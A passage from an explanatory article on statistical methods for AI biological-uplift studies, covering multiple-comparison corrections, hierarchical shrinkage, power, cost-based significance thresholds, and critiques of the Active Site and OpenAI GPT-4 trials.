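| 50% without the model, 60% with it | 210 | 100 | 430 |
| 20% without the model, 24% with it | 3,900 | 440 | 1,900 |

On the easier tasks, the composite needs more people than the average but fewer than a corrected test on one task. On the harder tasks, fewer than one person in seventy completes all three even with the model, so the composite is almost useless in a study of ordinary size. An evaluator who overestimates how easy the tasks are can lose most of the study's power.

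Positive correlation between tasks makes composite success more common, because the same people tend to succeed at every task. This correlation doesn't help if the model's effects differ between tasks. The FDA warns that a multi-component endpoint may miss a benefit if its components show limited agreement.

### Pulling each task towards the average

A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, gives each task its own estimate but uses the other tasks' results to improve it. It treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution, with an average and a spread that the data help to estimate. If one task's result is far above the others, part of the gap is probably luck, so the model pulls that estimate towards the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage or partial pooling.

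Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, give the formula for the simplest case, which can be written as:

new estimate = average + w × (task's own estimate − average), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here, s is the standard error of the task's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across tasks. If the true effects differ widely, w is near 1 and the estimates barely move. If nearly all the variation is noise, w is near 0 and every task gets almost the same estimate.

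Suppose five tasks, each done by different people, show improvements of 14, 10, 2, 1 and −2 percentage points, with a standard error of 6 points each. The average is 5. The five estimates have a variance of 45. Chance alone would give 36 (6²), which leaves about 9 as the estimated variance of the true effects. The weight is 9/(9 + 36), or 0.2, so each task's adjusted estimate is a fifth as far from the average as the original.

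| Task | Own estimate (95% interval) | After shrinkage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 (2.2 to 25.8) | 6.8 (−0.3 to 13.9) |
| B | 10 (−1.8 to 21.8) | 6.0 (−1.1 to 13.1) |
| C | 2 (−9.8 to 13.8) | 4.4 (−2.7 to 11.5) |
| D | 1 (−10.8 to 12.8) | 4.2 (−2.9 to 11.3) |
| E | −2 (−13.8 to 9.8) | 3.6 (−3.5 to 10.7) |

Task A is significant on its own but not after shrinkage. It also fails the Bonferroni correction, which widens its interval to between −1.5 and 29.5 but leaves the estimate at 14. Shrinkage moves the estimate and narrows the interval. (The intervals allow for uncertainty about the average but treat τ as known. A full analysis would allow for uncertainty in τ as well, and with only five tasks that would matter.)

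Differences between tasks shrink too. Tasks A and E start 16 points apart, or 1.9 standard errors. Shrinkage reduces the gap to 3.2 points but reduces its uncertainty by a smaller proportion, so the gap is now only 0.8 standard errors. The model therefore makes surprising differences harder to claim without needing to count the comparisons.

### Whether shrinkage can replace a correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima argue that a pooled analysis can usually replace corrections for multiple comparisons. They reason that effects are rarely exactly zero, so the serious mistakes are getting an effect's direction wrong and greatly exaggerating its size, rather than the false positives that corrections guard against. This reasoning fits many comparisons between AI models, since two versions of a model probably differ at least slightly in every category.

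A well-known example of a hierarchical model uses data from eight American high schools that each tested a coaching programme for a college entrance exam. One school's estimated gain was 28 points, with a standard error of 15, while the others ranged from −3 to 18. The model reduced the 28 to 11 and put all eight estimates between 5 and 11.

Gelman and colleagues then simulated 1,000 such studies and compared all 28 pairs of schools in each. The true effects varied modestly between schools, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

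| Simulated studies of eight schools | Ordinary comparisons | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differed significantly | 7% | 0.5% |
| Of those, right about which school was better | 63% | 89% |
| Studies with at least one significant pair | 47% | 5% |

Without a correction, more than a third of the significant differences were in the wrong direction. The hierarchical model found very few significant differences, and they were usually in the right direction. When the simulated effects varied twice as much, it found significant differences in 3% of pairs, and 96% of those were in the right direction.

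A correction such as Bonferroni's depends only on the number of tests, while a hierarchical model adjusts according to the data. Gelman and colleagues compared average maths scores in the US states, where real differences are large, and found more differences with a hierarchical model than with a procedure that controls the false discovery rate. They also analysed an infant health programme at eight sites, with separate estimates for lighter and heavier babies. Four of the Bonferroni-corrected intervals included zero, but none of the intervals from the hierarchical model did.

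The argument depends on the tasks being exchangeable, meaning that the evaluator has no reason beforehand to expect a larger effect on one than on another. That is plausible for one programme at eight sites. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that studies with several different outcomes often need a more complicated model. An evaluator with ten hacking tasks and ten biology tasks could let each set have its own average, but would have to justify the grouping.

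For safety work, the greater worry is a model that is dangerous on one task and harmless on the rest. If the true effect on task A were 14 points, the estimate of 6.8 would understate it by about half. The usual assumption of normally distributed effects makes isolated large effects seem implausible. A distribution with heavier tails would shrink them less, but five tasks provide very little evidence about how heavy the tails are.

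Gelman and colleagues also accept that ordinary corrections can make sense where effects are close to zero. Their example is a claim that attractive parents have more daughters. True differences in sex ratios are so small that the null hypothesis is nearly correct. They count 20 comparisons that the researcher could reasonably have made, which gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, and the reported p-value of 0.015 is well above it.

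A later post on Gelman's blog, *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), makes the strongest version of the claim. It assumes that the model of the data is correct, and so is the prior distribution, which describes which effects are plausible before seeing the data. If either is wrong, no particular error rate is guaranteed, so a developer who must keep false alarms below 5% would have to check the rate by simulation.

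A hierarchical model also covers only the comparisons that the analyst puts into it. Gelman (2014), in *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, says he now spends lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons, and points to his work with Loken on forking paths. His worry is compatible with using a hierarchical model. Shrinkage can handle twenty tasks in the model, but it can't account for the scoring rule or group of participants that the analyst would have chosen if the data had looked different.

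Some questions can't be answered with any statistical model because the data lack the necessary information. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) studies leaderboards on which each AI model runs inside a scaffold, the software that lets it act as an agent. If one set of AI models ran only with one set of scaffolds and a second set only with others, no analysis can separate the effect of the AI models from that of the scaffolds. A hierarchical statistical model will still produce an estimate, but it will come mostly from the prior.

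Hierarchical models are still uncommon in AI evaluation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, introduced a framework for using them. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared this approach with three others and found that ignoring how the data are grouped can lead to false claims of significant differences. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups.

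### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues analyzed the data from their biology trial with a composite outcome, separate tests and a hierarchical model. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being randomly assigned to a group. The model group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff graded the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

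The primary outcome was success on all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues also named four secondary outcomes, one for each core task and one for an extension task. The risk ratio in the next table is the success rate in the model group divided by the rate in the internet-only group.

| Outcome | Model group | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | p-value | p-value × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
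| All three core tasks (primary) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 | – |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 | 0.236 |
| Second core task | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 | 1 |
| Third core task | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 | 0.768 |
| Extension task | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 | 1 |

The primary result rests on the nine people who succeeded, four in the model group and five in the internet-only group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The model group would have needed 13 successes to differ significantly from the internet-only group's five.

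Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher composite rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They assumed success rates on the three core tasks of 53%, 58.5% and 42% without models, and 58%, 85.5% and 63% with them. If success on one task were unrelated to success on another, the composite rates would be only 13% and 31%. They got the higher rates by assuming a correlation of 0.4 between two of the tasks.

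The actual successes were even more concentrated in the same people. If success on each task had been uncorrelated with success on the others, only one or two people in each group would have completed all three tasks at the observed rates. The successes were concentrated partly because participants could attempt the third core task only after succeeding at cell culture.

#### The four secondary outcomes

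Hong and colleagues didn't correct the secondary outcomes, saying that a correction would be "overly conservative" because each outcome reflects a distinct laboratory skill. But distinct skills would make the tests less correlated, and Bonferroni's correction is most conservative when tests are strongly correlated. If the four tests were independent and the model had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 18.5%.

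In the main analysis, cell culture was not significant even before correction. The correction does change the result for the 128 people who completed the study by attending at least 35 sessions. In this group, 51 of 64 people with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 of 64 without. Multiplying the p-value of 0.025 by four gives 0.10, which is no longer significant. Holm's procedure gives the same figure because cell culture has the smallest of the four p-values.

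The results of the two analyses are more similar than their p-values make them look. The model group leads by 11 successes in both (53 to 42 and 51 to 40). Leaving out people who missed too many sessions removed two successes from each group and 21 failures in total, so the lead grew relative to the number of people only because fewer people were counted. Excluding people after random assignment can also unbalance the groups if having a model affects who stays.

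Besides the nineteen tests counted earlier, the appendix reports eight tests of partial success, none significant, and another test of completion times. That test gives p-values of 0.012 for cell culture and 0.016 for the warm-up task. Multiplying the smaller p-value by the five tasks tested gives 0.06.

#### What the hierarchical model added

After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks. The model also allowed for differences in skill between participants.

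| Estimate | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Probability that models help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | – |
| Core sequence, hierarchical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 78% |
| A new task of the same kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% |

(The intervals from the hierarchical model are credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the model and its priors are right.)

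The model group's success rate was 21% lower before pooling and an estimated 32% higher after it. The nine composite successes provide little information by themselves, so the pooled estimate depends mainly on the five individual tasks, and the model group did better on four of them. Pooling also made the interval much narrower. Both intervals include 1, so the data are still compatible with no benefit.

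How much to trust the new estimate depends on whether the five tasks belong together. Pooling them is slightly at odds with the reason for not correcting the secondary outcomes, which was that the tasks measure distinct skills. The pooled estimate could also count the same help twice, because under the rule about attempting cell culture first, a model that helped only with cell culture would also let more people attempt the third core task.

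Hong and colleagues compared four models by how well each predicted held-out results. Allowing for individual skill improved the score by about 54 points, while pooling across tasks improved it by only about two, so the data do little to settle whether to pool. The overall estimate was similar in all four models, but the estimates for individual tasks were not.

The estimate for a new task corresponds to the broader of NIST's two questions and is based on only five tasks. Hong and colleagues conclude that the average effect is unlikely to exceed a 2.6-fold increase for novices using mid-2025 models on similar tasks.

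#### Why 21 of 22 steps are not 22 results

The model group's lead on 21 of the 22 steps is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps within each task are nested. The number of steps is also a matter of choice. Active Site's own summary has the model group ahead on 16 of 17 steps. If steps were independent coin tosses, a lead at least that large would occur about once in 7,300 tries, compared with once in 180,000 for 21 of 22. Dividing the same work into more steps makes the lead look 25 times less likely to arise by chance, even though the number of participants is the same.

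Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later checked participants' notebooks and found that one step had been scored too generously. The original scoring passed 56 of the 60 people in the model group who reached it, but only 33 had made the right choice in their last attempt. Whether the model group would keep its lead on that step depends on how the same check would change the internet-only group's figure. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

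#### What a trial with low power can rule out

Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and about half that power to detect a doubling. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take roughly 320 people per group, four times as many as took part.

The trial still rules out some larger effects. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 percentage points. The 95% interval for the actual difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points, so a 15-point gain is very unlikely for these participants and models, but a doubling of the odds remains possible. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that had a researcher on the trial, reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat because of the result.

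METR says that the trial cost $1.9 million and that most of this was fixed, so letting participants use another AI model would be straightforward. But a separate group for each additional model would add another comparison with the internet-only group, and dividing the same 153 people among more groups would reduce the power of every comparison.

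## When a correction hides a real effect: OpenAI's 2024 biological risk study

A study loses statistical power if it divides the same people among more groups, or if it tests them on many outcomes and corrects for every test. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study that did the latter, and critics argued that the correction hid a real effect.

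### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI tested whether people did better on research tasks related to biological threats with GPT-4 and the internet than with the internet alone. The participants were 50 experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each cohort could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, which made four groups of 25. Everyone did five written tasks in one session of up to five hours. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which group it came from. The other two measures were the time each task took and how difficult the participants found it.

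| Average gain with GPT-4, in points | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The other three measures showed no clear effect. The two cohorts aren't directly comparable, because the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answers dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. An average over all 100 people therefore mixes the effects of two versions of GPT-4.

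OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test, which compares two averages, for each measure on each task in each cohort. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, no difference was significant. Tests that compared the ranks of the scores instead of their averages gave the same result. But OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so not corrected for multiple comparisons.

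In describing the tests, OpenAI doesn't say what number it divided the threshold by. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests, which would give a threshold of 0.001. Counting only the ten accuracy tests would give a threshold of 0.005. In the footnote, OpenAI also gives no p-value for total accuracy and doesn't say whether it is referring to the experts, the students or everyone together.

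It probably doesn't mean the students alone. With 25 people per group, a difference must be about 0.47 standard deviations to be significant in a single one-sided test. The experts' gain of 0.88 points meets that threshold if the standard deviation of their average scores was below about 1.9 points. The students' gain of 0.25 points would need a standard deviation below about 0.5, which is very little variation on a ten-point scale. OpenAI published its raw data, so anyone can calculate the missing p-values.

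### What the correction cost

If GPT-4 really improved a score by 0.7 standard deviations, the expected result with 25 people per group would be 2.47 standard errors above zero. A single one-sided test requires a result of 1.645 standard errors, which gives it 80% power to detect the improvement. Correcting for 50 tests raises the threshold to 3.09 and lowers the power to 27%.

| Tests counted | Threshold | Power | People per group for 80% power |
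|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 25 |
| 5 (accuracy on each task, one cohort) | 0.01 | 56% | 41 |
| 10 (accuracy on each task, both cohorts) | 0.005 | 46% | 48 |
| 25 (every measure on each task, one cohort) | 0.002 | 34% | 56 |
| 50 (every measure on each task, both cohorts) | 0.001 | 27% | 63 |

(These figures use a normal approximation. The t-test itself has slightly less power.)

At a threshold of 0.001, a difference must be at least 0.87 standard deviations to be significant. A study that measured the true effect of 0.7 exactly would therefore report no significant difference.

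The 27% applies to one test, but the study tested the experts' accuracy on five tasks. If GPT-4 improved every task by 0.7 standard deviations, and scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.3, at least one of the five tests would be significant about 67% of the time. A single uncorrected test of total accuracy would detect the same effect 98% of the time. Five nonsignificant results are therefore some evidence against an effect that large on every task, but about a third of such studies would produce them even if the effect were real.

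With a threshold of 0.001, "not significant" also covers very different results. All 50 p-values could have been near 0.5, or a dozen could have been near 0.01. By chance alone, an average of 2.5 of the 50 would fall below 0.05. OpenAI didn't report in its written account how many did, although that number would have been much more informative than the fact that none passed the corrected threshold.

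The usual remedy for low power is a larger sample. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample could reveal only very large effects, but it had reason to keep the study small because each participant learned something about a dangerous subject and it expected to repeat the evaluation with new people. Restoring 80% power under a correction for 50 tests would have meant exposing about 250 people to that information instead of 100.

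The scoring probably reduced statistical power too. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points out that people who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones. Someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. Such rules tend to spread scores out for reasons unrelated to knowledge, which makes a given improvement harder to detect.

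Walsh describes the dispute as if all the results would have been significant without the correction. The footnote says this only about total accuracy.

### Marcus's three objections

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI had used the wrong test and so understated the risk. He assumed the mistake was unintentional and described it as the opposite of p-hacking, in which researchers try many tests until a weak result looks significant.

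#### One question needs no correction

Marcus accepts the Bonferroni correction when someone searches many unrelated comparisons without a hypothesis. But he says this study was meant to answer one question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, so it needed only one test. According to the footnote, that test would have been significant.

He is right that a single outcome researchers name in advance needs no correction, and adding up the five tasks makes sense because they measured stages of one process. His argument is weaker on whether accuracy was named in advance, because OpenAI lists five measures without calling any of them primary. OpenAI describes its aim as measuring access to dangerous information, and both accuracy and completeness are natural measures of that.

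#### Five tasks out of five

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task. Marcus notes that more experts reached this score with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks. The chance of five coin tosses all landing on a side chosen beforehand is 1 in 32, or 3.1%. He concludes that the result is significant "even by that crude measure".

But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the five leads aren't independent. If the differences are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of tasks, the chance of a lead on all five is exactly one in six.

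| Correlation between tasks | GPT-4 group leads on five of five | GPT-4 groups lead on at least nine of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 8% |

The last column relates to a prediction by an academic whom Marcus consulted, who expected a combined test to be "massively significant" because nine of ten comparisons went the same way. The ten comparisons come from two separate cohorts, so they are better evidence than five from one cohort, but they are far from ten independent results. Counting how many comparisons went the same way also ignores the size of the differences. A test of each person's total score avoids both problems, because it treats each person as one observation and uses the size of every difference.

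Marcus also points to one task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the score of 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. He describes the experts with GPT-4 as four times as likely to succeed. But only five people reached that score, and at least four of the five would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time by chance, so the difference wouldn't be significant even without a correction.

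Counting high scores instead of averaging also wastes information, as Marcus himself says. Splitting a normally distributed score at its median loses about as much precision as discarding a third of the participants. Splitting at 8, a score few people reached on some tasks, can lose more.

His conclusion that the model helped experts much more than students needs its own test. If the standard error of the gain was about 0.5 points in each cohort, the difference between the experts' gain of 0.88 and the students' gain of 0.25 is less than one standard error. The data would then provide little evidence about whether the experts gained more.

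#### No effect was not the same as no proof

Marcus's third objection is that a non-significant result can't prove the null hypothesis, especially with 25 people per group. This is correct, but OpenAI doesn't claim to have proved the null hypothesis. It says that GPT-4 "may increase" experts' access to such information, and calls the uplift too small to be conclusive.

The study's summary makes a stronger claim, that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". This claim puts an upper limit on the effect, which a significance test doesn't provide. If the experts' total accuracy only just reached a p-value of 0.05, the 95% interval for their gain would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points. OpenAI would then have to argue that a gain of almost two points out of ten is mild. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, would have required OpenAI to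 state this before the study.

One of Marcus's complaints is that OpenAI didn't name its statistical test, but it did so in an appendix. He ends by asking for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, which would need no correction. Such a study would settle more than another analysis of the same 100 people.

### Whether total accuracy was picked afterwards

The footnote is open to the opposite criticism. If OpenAI or a critic looked at all the results and then chose total accuracy because it was significant, the uncorrected p-value would be too low.

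Five measures in two cohorts give ten totals to choose from, and combining the cohorts adds five more. If GPT-4 had no effect and the ten totals were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one being significant at 0.05. The real chance is probably lower, because people who give accurate answers tend to give complete ones too. OpenAI also tried several cut-offs for a high score, which adds to the choices.

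Correcting for the ten totals would still have been much milder than correcting for all 50 tests. The threshold would be 0.005 instead of 0.001, and each total would keep the advantage of pooling five tasks. In the example with an improvement of 0.7 standard deviations on every task, the test of total accuracy would have 88% power even at 0.005. The footnote doesn't give the p-value, so we can't tell whether the real result would pass.

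Accuracy probably wasn't an arbitrary choice. OpenAI lists it first and bases its analysis of high scores on it. OpenAI also points out that language models write long answers, so a higher score for completeness, the other measure with a noticeable gain, might show only that people had written more. Someone choosing one measure before the study could easily have chosen accuracy for these reasons.

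The analysis of high scores only weakly supports an effect on accuracy. When OpenAI counted the tasks on which each expert scored at least 7, or at least 8, the GPT-4 group did better, and the difference was moderately large but not statistically significant. The result therefore depends on how the evaluator scores accuracy, though this doesn't contradict the footnote, because cut-offs lose information.

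The study can fairly be read as suggestive evidence of an effect on experts' accuracy. Correcting for every task and measure was too strict for the question OpenAI had asked, but the uncorrected test is fully valid only if OpenAI had planned to use total accuracy as the outcome.

### Which error costs more

OpenAI itself raises the objection that matters most for safety, which is that many modern statistical methods aim to limit false positives, whereas false negatives are "potentially much more costly" in evaluations of model risk. It designed the study as a tripwire, a test that warns a developer to take more care and investigate further, so missing a real danger would give false reassurance.

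Yet OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, a strict safeguard that protects only against false positives, while arguing that false negatives were probably worse. The study's appendix acknowledges this problem, but the main finding is still based on the corrected tests.

Marcus similarly argues that a small improvement in the average might matter, because the harm could be enormous if a model helped even one malicious expert succeed. That is a reason to take weak evidence seriously, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

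False positives also do harm. A developer might delay a useful model, or add safeguards that block legitimate biologists. A tripwire that goes off for every model stops being informative, and people may begin to ignore it. The right threshold depends on how these harms compare with the harm of missing a real effect, and choosing 0.05 already involves an assumption about that.

*Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* (Mudge, Baker and colleagues, 2012) makes this point with environmental studies. If the threshold is always 0.05, a company can run a study so small that it would detect only extreme damage, then report no significant effect. The company would lose some business from a false positive, while a false negative would leave the damage in place. A developer testing its own model has the same incentive, and a strict correction makes a reassuring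 result even easier to get.

One of their examples compares tadpole numbers in eight lakes that never had fish and three from which fish had been removed. The lakes that never had fish averaged about 30 tadpoles per ten metres of shore and the others about 10, but the p-value was 0.14. With so few lakes, a test at 0.05 would miss a difference of 1.5 standard deviations about half the time. That difference is almost 90% of the average in the lakes that never had fish.

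### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Mudge and colleagues propose choosing the threshold that minimises the average of the two error rates, weighted by their costs. The evaluator first has to name a critical effect size, the smallest effect that would matter. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* writes the calculation in a form that also includes how likely an effect is beforehand:

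expected cost = (1 − P) × alpha × C₀ + P × beta × C₁

P is the probability that the effect exists, and beta is the probability of missing it if it does exist. C₀ is the cost of a false positive, and C₁ is the cost of a false negative. Lowering alpha reduces the first term of the sum but increases beta, which increases the second term. The best threshold minimizes the total.

A computer can find it by trial. *Optimal alpha reduces error rates in gene expression studies* describes the search: try a value of alpha, calculate beta, average the two, move alpha slightly, and continue until the average stops improving. For a one-sided test on normally distributed results there is also a formula. If the expected result is d standard errors above zero when the effect is real, the evaluator should call a result significant when it is at least this many standard errors above zero:

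d/2 + ln(K)/d, where K = (1 − P) × C₀ / (P × C₁)

K is the ratio of the expected harm from calling every result significant when there is no effect to the expected harm from missing every real effect. In the example with 25 people per group and an effect of 0.7 standard deviations, d is 2.47. If an effect is as likely as not and both errors are equally harmful, K is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The cut-off is then 1.24 standard errors, or a significance threshold of 0.11. The next table keeps the even odds and varies how harmful the errors are.

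| Cost of a false negative compared with a false positive | Best threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.015 | 62% |
| One fifth | 0.03 | 72% |
| Equal | 0.11 | 89% |
| 5 times | 0.28 | 97% |
| 10 times | 0.38 | 98% |

The formula can also be run backwards to find how bad a false positive must be, relative to a false negative, for a given threshold to be the best choice. With these odds, 0.05 is best if a false positive is about 2.7 times as bad as a false negative, and 0.001 is best only if it is about 98 times as bad. OpenAI's stated view is the reverse, that a false negative is worse.

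The assumption of even odds matters as much as the relative harm of the two errors, and it may not hold when there are many comparisons. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tests but expects only one real effect, so P is 0.02 for each test. If both errors are equally harmful, the best threshold is about 0.0025, not far from Bonferroni's 0.001. If a false negative is ten times as harmful, the best threshold is 0.03. A strict threshold can therefore be right for a wide search in which real effects are rare. It is harder to justify for five related tasks on which researchers already suspect that the model helps, because adding such tasks doesn't make an effect on each one less likely.

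The formula adds up the harm from each error. If one false alarm would delay a release and more would make no difference, it is better to control the family-wise error rate.

A threshold of 0.38 is more reasonable as the first of two stages than as a single test, which a harmless model would fail more than a third of the time. Suppose the evaluator repeats the study with new participants whenever the first p-value is below 0.38, and acts only if the second is below 0.05. The overall false positive rate is then 0.38 × 0.05, or 1.9%, and the overall power is 0.98 × 0.80, or 78%. The evaluator would have to run a second study for more than a third of harmless models, which is easy if the test is automated but not if it teaches people about a dangerous subject.

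The method can't make up for a sample that is too small. If an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would be dangerous, is as likely to be present as absent, and a false alarm is as bad as a missed effect, the best p-value threshold for 25 people per group is about 0.30. The study would then raise a false alarm 30% of the time when there is no effect, and miss the effect 30% of the time when there is one. No other threshold does better on average, so reducing these errors requires more data or a more precise measure.

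Choosing the critical effect size is probably the hardest step. OpenAI writes that it didn't know how much additional access to information would be dangerous. It is also uncertain how serious each type of error is relative to the other, and Mudge and colleagues recommend treating them as equally serious unless there is a strong reason not to. Evaluators should record both choices before seeing the results. Otherwise a developer that got a p-value of 0.08 could weight the errors to support either conclusion.

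### Later recommendations

Researchers have since drawn very different lessons about how strict an uplift study should be.

#### Correct leniently and show both p-values

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They recommend a significance threshold of 0.05 with at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern. They also favour lenient corrections and ask researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals.

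Reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values would have prevented much of the dispute about OpenAI's study. Readers could have seen how many of the tests had small p-values and applied whatever correction suited their question. Higher power would require more participants. To detect an effect of 0.7 standard deviations, a single one-sided test needs about 45 people per group for 95% power, compared with 25 for 80% power.

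Vaccaro and colleagues don't say how lenient a correction should be, so two teams could follow their advice and reach different conclusions from the same data. Their example of an effect worth detecting is a fivefold improvement in performance, but on OpenAI's ten-point scale, a group that averaged more than 2 points without the model couldn't improve that much even with perfect answers. Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 1.15 for OpenAI's study, a 15% improvement. Whether that is reassuring depends on what an extra point means in practice.

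Their review covers nine evaluations of harmful uplift, and OpenAI's is the only one they list as having public data. The study attracted more statistical criticism than most, partly because critics had more to examine.

#### One primary outcome and a stricter threshold

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because the field is young, researchers can analyse their data in many ways, and early false positives could set bad precedents. The guidelines relax this threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

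Using 0.005 as a simple pass mark would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view of how bad each kind of error is. For an effect of 0.7 standard deviations and 25 people per group, a one-sided test at that level has 46% power. If such an effect is equally likely to be real or absent, 0.005 is the best threshold only if a false positive is about 27 times as bad as a false negative. The guidelines cover every kind of trial, including studies of whether AI makes workers more productive. A false claim of benefit may well be the worse mistake in those studies, but a claim that a model is dangerous calls for a different balance between false positives and false negatives.

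Two other recommendations make the threshold less strict in practice. The first is to treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence, with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong", so that a p-value of 0.03 would still count as some evidence. The second is to name a single primary outcome in advance, or a composite with weights that researchers can justify. If total accuracy had been the primary outcome, the threshold would have been 0.005 instead of 0.001, and the study would have had much more power because the total pools five tasks.

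The guidelines list uncorrected multiple comparisons, such as testing 12 outcomes in four subgroups, as a threat to a trial's conclusions. They also advise planning for effects of only 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting effects of that size with 80% power at a two-sided threshold of 0.005 would take roughly 170 to 300 people per group, compared with 25 in OpenAI's study.

#### Describe what happened and skip the test

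Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reject formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies altogether. In a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, they asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to complete a three-day procedure. Three of the five people with an AI model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group and three in the internet group had finished.

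With five people per group, a test has almost no chance of detecting an effect. Chance alone would produce a first-attempt difference at least this large 26% of the time. One group would need at least four more successes than the other to reach a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

Romero-Severson and colleagues would rather record the mistakes people make at each step and how they use the model than simply run a larger test. They think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. During early trials, for example, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. This error suggests where the model fails and what a developer could restrict, but an average score would have hidden it.

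Their rule of thumb for sample size is 1 divided by the chance that a determined person would give up on the AI after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the model group should have about 100 people, so that the study can catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing such a success at least once, and a 95% chance would take about 300.

Description is a good way to find out how a model helps, but it doesn't avoid the multiple comparisons problem. Observers who watch ten people do dozens of things will notice some striking differences between the groups by chance. The results are consistent with uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but also with no uplift. They argue that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from these studies, but a developer deciding whether to release a model does, and without a stated rule it has to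 rely on its impression of the results.

#### A strict correction with a larger sample

Strict corrections remain in use. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a study by Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights with 527 participants in four domains. They count uplift as material only if a measure is significant at the 5% level after Bonferroni's correction and improves by at least 10% of its scale, both when people use the model to write a plan and when they use it to revise one. One of the four domains met this rule.

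OpenAI's result for experts would also have narrowly missed the minimum effect. Ten percent of the 1-to-10 scale is 0.9 points, and the experts' average gain in accuracy was 0.88. A minimum effect is useful because evaluators must state what size of improvement matters, but a fixed share of the scale doesn't show how much danger that improvement represents.

With the larger sample, the correction is less likely to hide a real effect. For the comparison of newly written plans, most domains had about 45 people with the model and 90 without it. At a threshold of 0.001, a comparison of that size would have about 77% power to detect an effect of 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 27% in OpenAI's study. The rule also requires a second comparison to pass, so its chance of detecting an effect of that size on any one measure is at most about 77%.

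## Showing that a model is safe on every task

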